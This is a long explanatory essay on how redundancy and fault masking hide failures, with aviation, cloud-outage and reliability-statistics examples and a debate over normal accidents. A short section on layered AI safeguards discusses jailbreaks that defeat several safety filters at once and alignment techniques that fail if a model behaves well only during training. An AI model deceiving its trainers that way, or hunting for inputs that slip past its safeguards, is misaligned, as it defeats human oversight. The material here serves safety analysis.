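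Accelerometer number 5 gave a high reading when it failed, whereas most failed accelerometers read zero. About 18 minutes after take-off, as the aircraft climbed through 36,500 feet, the acceleration values going to the flight computers jumped within a fraction of a second, and nothing marked them as invalid. The nose rose to about 18 degrees. The aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, at up to 10,560 feet a minute, and its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The cockpit display indicated that the aircraft was close to both its maximum speed and a stall.

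The pilot in command disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but the automatic throttle was still armed and added thrust. The aircraft descended 4,000 feet, then climbed 2,000 when the crew briefly re-engaged the autopilot. They flew back to Perth by hand and landed with nobody hurt. They had no checklist for unreliable airspeed. Boeing provided one for its other aircraft types but relied on redundancy to prevent the problem on the 777. According to the ATSB, the crew faced a situation that people had considered "not possible".

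### How the error survived

The software error was itself a masked fault. It was present in every version of the unit's software up to the one on this aircraft, and the original certification tests missed it. In version 03, other functions happened to suppress its effects. The manufacturer revised those functions in version 04, released in December 1998, to make workshop repairs easier. This exposed the error again, more than six years before the upset.

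No certification test had combined an accelerometer that failed with a high reading, a power cycle and a large failure in a second accelerometer. The combination was also rare in service. The manufacturer found four other units of this type in which two accelerometers had failed, and none had sent out wrong values.

Another leftover, the flight computers' *mid-value select* function, helped the crew. It limited the effect of abnormal readings by comparing them with those of a separate backup unit. Boeing kept the function even though it no longer seemed necessary, because analysis and tests during development had indicated that such readings could not occur. The ATSB found that it had prevented a more severe upset. Deleting everything without a current purpose would have helped on Ariane 5, but here it would have removed this protection.

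Four weeks after the flight, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered all 777 operators to install version 03, which still contained the error but suppressed its effects. Reverting to an older version had made things worse at Knight, but here it restored the mechanism that hid the fault. The manufacturer then removed the error in version 08, which it tested by making several parts fail and turning the power off and on.

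### Lessons about masking

Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, accept that masking failures keeps essential services running, gives crews fewer checklists to work through, and lets maintenance teams postpone minor repairs until a scheduled service. But they worry that crews and technicians may not notice the protection gradually wearing away. When another failure gets through, the crew must deal with a problem that their training and manuals don't cover, because the designers expected the system to handle it.

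They recommend giving crews some information about hidden failures whenever designers cannot guarantee that the system will cope with them. They also want designers to write requirements for several faults at once, because the unit was tested against its original requirements, which did not include this sequence. The first recommendation might have made little difference to this crew. They saw a message that the unit was faulty only at about the time of the upset, and it did not tell them what was wrong. Earlier information would have helped mainly if it had led somebody to replace the unit.

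Johnson and Holloway conclude that a failure casts doubt on other software developed in the same way, because aviation software certification standards concentrate on how developers work. The manufacturers reviewed the unit's software for similar problems and found none. Johnson and Holloway point out that outsiders cannot easily check why a test was left out, because the design records are likely to be commercially sensitive.

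A filter can also hide a problem most of the time and, rarely, let it through. On Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, one of three reference units began sending brief false readings, or spikes. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that the flight computers normally averaged two readings of the angle at which the air met the wings. If either strayed too far from the middle of the three readings, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next pair without comparing them. Airbus knew that spikes could occur on many flights, and this filter normally removed them. But on this flight, a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. In Airbus's reconstruction, the computers averaged a false 50.6 degrees with a true 2.3, got about 26, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. At least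 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. Airbus had added the 1.2-second delay after a test flight in 1991 revealed a different weakness, and its safety assessment had concluded that no single unit could make the new filter fail. The ATSB knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus redesigned the filter.

### Errors that programs were meant to survive

Large computing services also tolerate small failures. A *distributed system* runs on many computers, and if one stops, the others should take over its work. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined why such systems still go down. They chose 198 user-reported failures at random from five widely used systems: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. For each failure, they studied the report and the discussion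 between users and developers.

Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. In 92% of the catastrophic cases, the software detected an error that should not have been fatal, such as a missing file or a computer that did not respond, and then handled it badly. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the mistakes in 58% of the catastrophic cases. Some error handlers were empty or contained only a programmer's note to finish them later.

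Error-handling code runs only when something else goes wrong, so a mistake in it can remain unnoticed through years of normal use. When an error finally occurs, the faulty code turns it into an outage instead of containing it. The original failures often required an unusual series of events in a particular order, which a tester would be unlikely to guess. Testers can often expose the mistake without reproducing the whole series, by forcing the error directly and checking how the code handles it. Almost all the failures could be reproduced with three computers or fewer.

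Like Google's zero-day shares, the 92% is not a failure rate, because the sample leaves out every case in which an error handler worked. The figure does support testing error handlers more thoroughly, because they are often the last protection before an outage.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia became unreachable because it had an empty entry in the *domain name system* (DNS), the directory that computers use to find one another. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly produced new plans specifying which machines each entry should list. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, each running in a different location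 so that the loss of one would not stop the updates.

Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the previous one. It waited and tried again if another Enactor was updating the same entry. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks its plan and starts applying it | |
| 2 | Keeps retrying several entries | Applies a much newer plan to every entry |
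| 3 | Writes its old plan over the newer one in DynamoDB's main entry | Starts deleting old plans |
| 4 | | Deletes the old plan, which is now in use |

Deleting the plan removed every machine from the entry and left the system in an inconsistent state. This prevented all three Enactors from applying later plans, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

Every step had a sensible purpose. Because of the retries and spare Enactors, a slow Enactor normally did no harm, which may be why nobody had noticed that its check could go out of date. Checking again just before each write would probably have stopped the old plan from replacing the new one. A rule against deleting a plan in use would have kept the entry from becoming empty.

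The engineers restored the entry in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption to other services lasted until the following afternoon. AWS's system for starting rented servers had to renew a short-term registration, or lease, for each physical machine, and it needed DynamoDB to do so. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, there were so many to renew that attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system.

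Later, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service because some new servers did not yet have their network settings. The engineers had to turn off the automatic response. A backup for AWS's customer support site also failed. The site could bypass an account-checking system if that system returned no successful response, but this time the system returned wrong responses, and the site locked out legitimate users. Accelerometer 5 had caused a similar problem on the 777 because it kept giving readings after it failed, while most failed accelerometers give zero.

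AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw and add further protections. It also began building tests of how its server-starting system recovers. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, later reported that AWS planned to use formal methods, which check a design mathematically, even for systems such as DynamoDB's DNS service.

### A workaround that hid a compiler fault

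A temporary repair can hide a fault that engineers do not know exists. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025; summarized in InfoQ, 2025) describes three software faults that made answers from its Claude language models worse between August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The second was a configuration mistake that corrupted some output, and the third was a compiler fault.

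Claude writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, and a sampling program chooses each token from the most likely candidates. On Google's TPU chips, parts of Anthropic's sampling program used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the program sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024.

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic installed a rewritten sampling program that corrected the difference in precision. Its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in *approximate top-k*, a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. With some settings, the compiled shortcut returned completely wrong results. The fault affected requests to the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. Anthropic undid the change and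 replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

The engineers who revised version 04 of the 777 software had made a similar mistake. In both cases, a change made for a good reason removed something that was suppressing an unknown fault. Anthropic's engineers knew why they had added the workaround but didn't know all of its effects.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it took too long to notice the problems. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's own tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. This ability to continue sensibly after a badly chosen word makes a model more useful, but it also makes a faulty sampling program harder to detect. The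 account comes from the company responsible, and outsiders can't easily check it.

### What reporting would change

Defenders of redundancy can point out that it prevents far more failures than it causes. Even in the 777 case, a backup unit and an apparently unnecessary filter reduced the danger. Airbus told the ATSB that modern aircraft with more complex systems have a lower accident rate than earlier generations. Training, engines and much else have changed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of redundancy, but it is evidence against the idea that complex protection has made flying more dangerous overall. Johnson and Holloway say they do not want to undermine redundancy.

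A system can tolerate a fault without hiding it from the people who could repair it. The 777's unit could have excluded accelerometer 5 and kept the aircraft flying, with a deadline for repair, but the accelerometer stayed in place for 1,510 days. A 30-day limit would have cut the time in which a second failure could bring it back into use to about a fiftieth. The message to technicians also needed to show the number of faults. By June 2005, the unit had lost an accelerometer, a processor and a gyroscope, but technicians saw the same message as after the first failure.

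More reporting can put technicians under time pressure by adding unscheduled repairs, and people stop reading warnings that rarely matter, as Knight's staff did with their emails. A useful report therefore has to reach somebody who must act on it, with a deadline that gets shorter as fewer working spares remain. The rules also need to cover combinations of faults. Before the upset, airlines could fly a 777 with its backup reference unit out of service. Boeing advised against this eight days after the upset, and the airline involved told its crews to check for failed accelerometers before each flight.

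Reporting would have helped less in the computing cases. AWS's Enactor became slow just before the outage, so an alert would have given engineers little time to respond. Anthropic could not have reported the compiler fault because it did not know about it, but it might have found the fault by comparing the shortcut's results with an exact calculation before removing the workaround. Engineers can also cause small failures deliberately to check whether the mechanisms meant to contain them still work.

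## Why a calculated probability near zero can mislead

The two-channel system in the last section would run for about 5 million hours on average before stopping, but that calculation assumed that no single cause could disable both channels. Engineers often use calculations like this to rule out a dangerous state.

Suppose each of the two guard switches on the power press wrongly reads "shut" one time in 1,000 when the operator opens the guard. The slide can come down behind an open guard only if both switches are wrong at once, so the designer multiplies 1/1,000 by 1/1,000 and gets one in a million.

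The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion depends on four assumptions: the designer has listed every way the slide could come down, the designer knows how often each switch fails, the switches fail independently, and the model describes the real press.

The list would be incomplete if a frayed wire could bypass both switches. If that happened once in 100,000 openings, it would be ten times as likely as the double failure, and better switches would not prevent it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe the same weakness in software reliability models in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Engineers often derive these models from the design, so the models omit gaps in the specification and cases where parts of the program run in an unplanned order.

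The failure rates may also be wrong. If one switch has welded shut and nobody has noticed, the chance of failure is one in 1,000. Engineers can usually estimate the failure rate of an ordinary switch from records of thousands like it, but new software has no such record, so they have to run it and see how often it fails.

### What failure-free hours can show

If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). This chance is about 5% when λT is 3, and smaller for higher failure rates. So after T hours of testing without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T.

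| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Even with 1,000 units running at once, the last row would take 340 years. Civil aviation uses the failure rate in that row as its limit for catastrophic failures, and the limit is not excessively strict. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

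Engineers can try to shorten the test by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

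Some systems avoid this problem because they can be tested faster than they run in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day in service, but can process ten a second in testing, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. They consider this optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. An aircraft's flight controls also receive about ten inputs a second in service, so testing them at that rate would save no time.

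Computers have become faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation than they could 20 years earlier. Confidence in the results is then limited by other doubts, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that checks the answers is right.

### Failures with a shared cause

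A *common-cause failure* occurs when several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Metal chips might jam both guard switches on the press, or a technician might install both incorrectly. On Ariane 5, the shared cause was the software that both guidance units ran.

Engineers often allow for this with a *beta factor*, the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause. If the beta factor is 5% for the guard switches, common causes disable both 0.05 × 1/1,000 of the time, or 5 times in 100,000. Independent double failures add only about 0.09 in 100,000. The total is about fifty times the original estimate of one in a million.

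Making each switch ten times as reliable would cut the probability of both failing independently a hundredfold, to one in 100 million, but with the same beta factor, the real probability of both failing would fall only tenfold, to about one in 200,000. A third switch would barely help if the shared causes disabled all three.

Butler and Finelli accept that physical faults in hardware can be nearly independent if the parts have separate housings, separate power supplies and good shielding, but they do not accept this for design errors, which come from human reasoning.

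### Twenty-seven programs

*N-version programming* uses redundancy to protect against design errors. Several teams write programs from the same specification, and the programs run on the same inputs and vote on the answer. If the programs fail independently, the vote should be far more reliable than any one program.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

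Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but gave wrong results at the programs' limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line.

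Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on 10% of those and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently on the hard inputs, both fail on 1% of them, or one input in 10,000 overall. A designer who multiplied the two overall rates would get one in a million, which is 100 times too low. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason why separately developed programs fail together.

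Algirdas Avižienis, who helped develop the definitions of fault, error and failure used earlier, was a leading advocate of N-version programming. He and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, with too small a problem, inadequate testing and no proper development process. In their own later study of six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

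In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They found no sign that their critics had tested independence. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 other programs, which one of the critics had worked on and which also rejected independence. The NASA result is stronger evidence than their defence of their own methods, because it came from a different set of programs. The critics' concern about scale was reasonable, though, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications.

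Voting still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 18, from 7 in 10,000 for a single program to 4 in 100,000 for three programs voting. If the programs had failed independently, three of average quality would have failed roughly 1.5 times in a million, nearly 500 times less often than one.

Experiments can show that programs which fail fairly often do not fail independently, but they cannot confirm independence in very reliable programs. In Butler and Finelli's example, programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not show any joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent.

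### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even with a complete list, accurate rates and a good estimate of shared causes, the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report on a risk gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is:

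P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. More precise calculations that lowered the reported figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the result. Even if the report claimed the catastrophe was impossible, making P(X|A) zero, the result would still be about one in a million.

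Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those in the theory, in the model built from it and in the calculations. They estimate how common these flaws are using evidence from other fields. According to one statistical model, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, where a miscalculation can kill a patient, 1% to 2% of drug doses contain an error. The researchers accept that physics may be less prone to error than more applied sciences.

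Correcting for a possible flaw in the calculation nearly always raises a risk estimate that is near zero. The flaw could just as easily have made the estimate too high, but an estimate that low has almost no room to fall.

The formula is less helpful for finding the true probability, because somebody has to guess how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails. Changing that guess from one in 1,000 to one in a million would lower the result to about two in a billion. Even if the safety argument is flawed, the machine may be safe for reasons the argument left out.

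Accounting for the chance that a calculation is flawed matters most when the estimate is very small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the chance of disaster would be about 10⁻¹⁸. That is still negligible for most purposes, but it is more than 10²² times the quoted figure.

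Ord and colleagues note that a second argument for safety reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one, provided that the two are independent. The problem with the guard switches applies here too, since both arguments may use the same mistaken theory or the same bad data.

### Grounds for stronger claims

Engineers can include shared causes of failure in the calculation, as the beta factor does, and estimate their frequency from past failures. This works well if the equipment is common and fails often enough to provide data. But for extremely reliable software, Butler and Finelli object that measuring how often programs fail together would take as long as testing the whole system.

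Engineers also have evidence besides a product's test results, such as the record of similar products. Some products that contain complex software have proved very reliable over long use in many copies. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year before a large outage in January 1990. A new product is more credible if it differs only slightly from an old one with a good record. But if a development method has succeeded in all ten previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives a chance of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%, that it will succeed next time. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure, far above one in a billion. They also show that someone who wants to claim a million hours of reliability after only 1,000 hours of testing must have more or less believed the claim before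 the test began.

Another approach is to argue that the software has no faults at all. This is plausible for some simple programs, and a program without faults never fails because of its design, however long it runs. In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that careful development and proof provide evidence for the "probability of perfection", the probability that the software has no faults, and do not directly support a particular failure rate.

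Testing can strengthen the evidence that a program is fault-free. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, define a program's *testability* as the probability that it will fail under test if it contains at least one fault. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a program is fault-free, and a faulty version would fail their tests 99% of the time. If the program passes, the chance that it contains a fault drops from 10% to about 0.1%. But the 99% figure may be too high, because the faults that people overlook while writing a program may also be the ones they forget to test for.

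There is no fixed limit to the reliability engineers can demonstrate, and Littlewood and Strigini say other writers have wrongly attributed such a claim to them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. But reliability requirements can grow faster than the evidence that systems meet them. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a target 100 times stricter than the one set for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier. They would prefer regulators either to admit that their confidence is limited or to accept a less demanding target openly, as a political decision about risk.

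### Layers of AI safeguards

Developers of AI systems also rely on several layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

One paper compared seven techniques for preventing AI systems from causing harm with seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques that developers can adopt most cheaply shared nearly all their weaknesses. These techniques include training a model on human ratings of its answers and training it on another AI's ratings. Both could fail, for example, if a model learned to behave well only during training, or if judging an answer turned out to be about as hard as producing one.

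Other combinations looked better. In one technique, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In another, developers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. The only weakness these two clearly shared was that a model might apply its training to new situations in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai based these ratings on judgment rather than experiments, and they call their analysis exploratory. Techniques that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail on the same occasion.

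More direct evidence comes from safeguards against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to do something its developers have trained it to refuse. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarizes a test of seven safeguards on one model, including text filters, a safety classifier and probes that read the model's internal activity. Every pair that the researchers could measure tended to fail together, but almost all of these correlations disappeared once the researchers accounted for the difficulty of each case. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) likewise found that two probes trained on the same data and reading the same network failed together only slightly more often than its baseline predicted.

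This suggests that many joint failures, like those of the two programs that failed together on hard inputs, come from attacks that are hard to stop rather than from a defect the safeguards share. Replacing one safeguard with a different kind may therefore not help much. The joint failures still matter because an attacker can search for the hard cases on purpose, just as Rowhammer attackers aimed several bit flips at one block of memory.

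Developers also use language models as judges of other models' answers, and may treat agreement among several judges as strong evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten such judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

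10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the researchers ignored the shared errors.

Choosing more accurate judges may increase the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built for making decisions tended to make the same errors. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human raters who supplied the correct answers disagreed with one another.

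N-version programming may face the same problem. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with it again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. Knight and Leveson's students had different educations and worked separately, but their programs still sometimes failed on the same inputs. Versions written by one model, or by several similar ones, could easily have more in common.

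Developers can avoid assuming that safeguards fail independently by measuring how often the whole set fails. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* recommends showing the same prompts to every safeguard, including the prompts that attackers developed against each of the others. The rule for failure-free hours then applies to attacks as well. If 3,000 attacks chosen at random from some collection all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below one in 1,000, though this estimate doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

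## Whether accidents from interactions can be avoided

A measured failure rate does not cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Perrow's argument that accidents are unavoidable in certain systems starts from failures of this kind. He developed the argument from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in an article, *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (1981), and a 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*. He later summarized it in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

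1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so small failures will occur in the equipment, the procedures, the operators' work or the design itself.
2. In a system with *interactive complexity*, two or more small failures can combine in a way that nobody anticipated.
3. If the system also has *tight coupling*, the effects spread before operators can understand and stop them.
4. The usual precautions, more warnings and more backup devices, add complexity and so create new combinations.
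5. Therefore a system with both properties will eventually have an accident of this kind, however hard its owners try to prevent it.

Perrow calls an accident caused by unanticipated interactions a *system accident*, or a *normal accident*. By "normal" he means that the risk is built into the system, not that such accidents are common. If such an accident could kill hundreds of people, he thinks society should abandon the system, scale it back sharply or completely redesign it.

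Dulac and colleagues describe one real example of the fourth premise. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow calls interactions *complex* if they are unplanned or unfamiliar and operators cannot see or immediately understand them. They are more likely where parts are close together, share a connection or feed back into one another, and where operators have to rely on indirect readings. By contrast, in a *linear* system, such as an assembly line, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is less linear, because trouble in one stage can appear somewhere else.

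In a *tightly coupled* system, a change in one part quickly affects others. Operators cannot delay or reorder the steps, there is only one way to do the job, and there is little slack in equipment, supplies or staff. They can rarely improvise a substitute, so they depend on the backups the designers provided.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly line | University |

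When part of a dam fails, other parts soon follow, but engineers can understand what happened. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can usually find another teacher or postpone a decision. Perrow's conclusion applies only to systems like the nuclear plant, where interactions are unexpected and failures spread quickly.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked their pipes. The reactor shut down automatically. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to release it and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

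Another instrument suggested that the reactor's cooling system had too much water, but the system was losing water and steam was forming inside it. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, which made the accident worse. About two hours after the accident began, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong. More than half of the core melted, but very little radioactive material escaped.

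Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. He thinks the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The accident was complex because the failures combined and the operators had readings that were correct but misleading. The coupling was tight because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the operators could not stop the process while they investigated.

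*High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post on the debate, quotes Perrow's verdict that "the system caused the accident, not the operators". That is fair to the operators, but it does not show that the accident was inevitable. Perrow writes that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He suspected that trying harder would not have been enough in the long run, but one accident at a company that apparently had not tried hard cannot show whether he was right.

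### Organizations with good records

Other researchers studied organizations that did dangerous work but had few accidents. In 1984, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying air traffic control, electricity networks, nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers. They called these *high-reliability organizations*. In the carrier study, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin and colleagues write that Perrow's idea of normal accidents appears to be as well grounded in experience as in theory.

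Researchers have attributed the good records to expert staff, attention to small problems, a strong commitment to safety and a willingness to learn. People also check one another's work. On an aircraft carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft.

These researchers also had an answer to a dilemma that Perrow considered nearly impossible to solve. Unexpected interactions require decisions by the people nearest the equipment, but tight coupling requires fast central control. The researchers reported that in a high-reliability organization, authority shifts during a crisis to whoever has the relevant knowledge. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

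Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that aborting a landing on an aircraft carrier is almost always safe because there is usually little traffic around it. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly towards another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot cannot see the whole situation, so the people who set the procedures or lay out the runways have to prevent such conflicts.

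The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are totals rather than rates, and they do not show how much of the decline came from good organization, because carriers also gained angled decks, steam catapults and mirror landing systems. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings still have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that in most hazardous work a catastrophe is conceivable every second. Counted that way, an organization would avoid 10,000 catastrophes in less than three hours, so nearly any organization would qualify.

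Perrow's defenders argue that air traffic control supports his theory. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between sectors, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. They say the system is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Perrow agrees that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling.

### Accidents as failures of control

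Leveson's main objection to both schools is that they confuse reliability with safety. *Reliability* is the probability that a component does what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that always delivers on time but poisons people living nearby is reliable but unsafe.

Perrow defines an accident as a failure that damages parts of the system and disrupts its output. He describes accidents as combinations of several small failures, which does not fit the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which no part failed. Leveson and colleagues accept his point that redundancy adds complexity and does not protect against design errors, but they reject the fourth premise as a general claim. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that do not need to interact, or shape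 connectors so that they fit only the right socket. These changes often make a system simpler.

In Leveson's view, safety depends on enforcing constraints, such as the rule that a press must not close while its guard is open. Machines, operators, managers and regulators all help enforce them, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate. Each controller acts on a *process model*, its picture of the system's current condition, and may do harm when that picture is wrong. For example, the lander's software registered a landing that had not happened, and a health minister who receives no reports of contaminated water may believe the supply is clean. Using a method of hazard analysis based on Leveson's view, engineers can look for places where such errors might occur before anyone lists the component failures.

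Any accident can probably be described afterwards as a failure of control. Viewing accidents this way is therefore useful for finding remedies, but it is weak evidence that engineers could have found the missing constraint beforehand.

In *On Emergent Misbehavior And How MILS Could Help* (2013), Rushby looks for the causes of accidents from interactions in requirements that nobody stated and interactions that nobody analysed. He considers whether such accidents are *emergent*, meaning that the whole system has a property its components lack, as traffic can have a jam but a single car cannot. He suspects the word is "more glitter than substance" here, because behaviour often looks emergent only until somebody explains it.

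Rushby sounds more hopeful than Perrow, but he calls his diagnosis very similar to Perrow's and says widespread misbehaviour of this kind seems inevitable. However, he also notes that the amount of safety-critical code in aircraft and spacecraft doubles every two years, a 32-fold increase in a decade, while the accident rate does not double with it. This counts against any simple link between code size and danger, though it doesn't show that the accident rate could fall to zero.

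### Nuclear weapons records

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory by studying formerly classified records on American nuclear weapons. In *Limits of safety*, a summary of the work, he reports previously unknown near-accidents and gives three reasons why safety has limits: extra safety devices often share hidden causes of failure, trouble in one tightly coupled system spreads quickly to others, and people protect their own group's interests instead of learning from mistakes.

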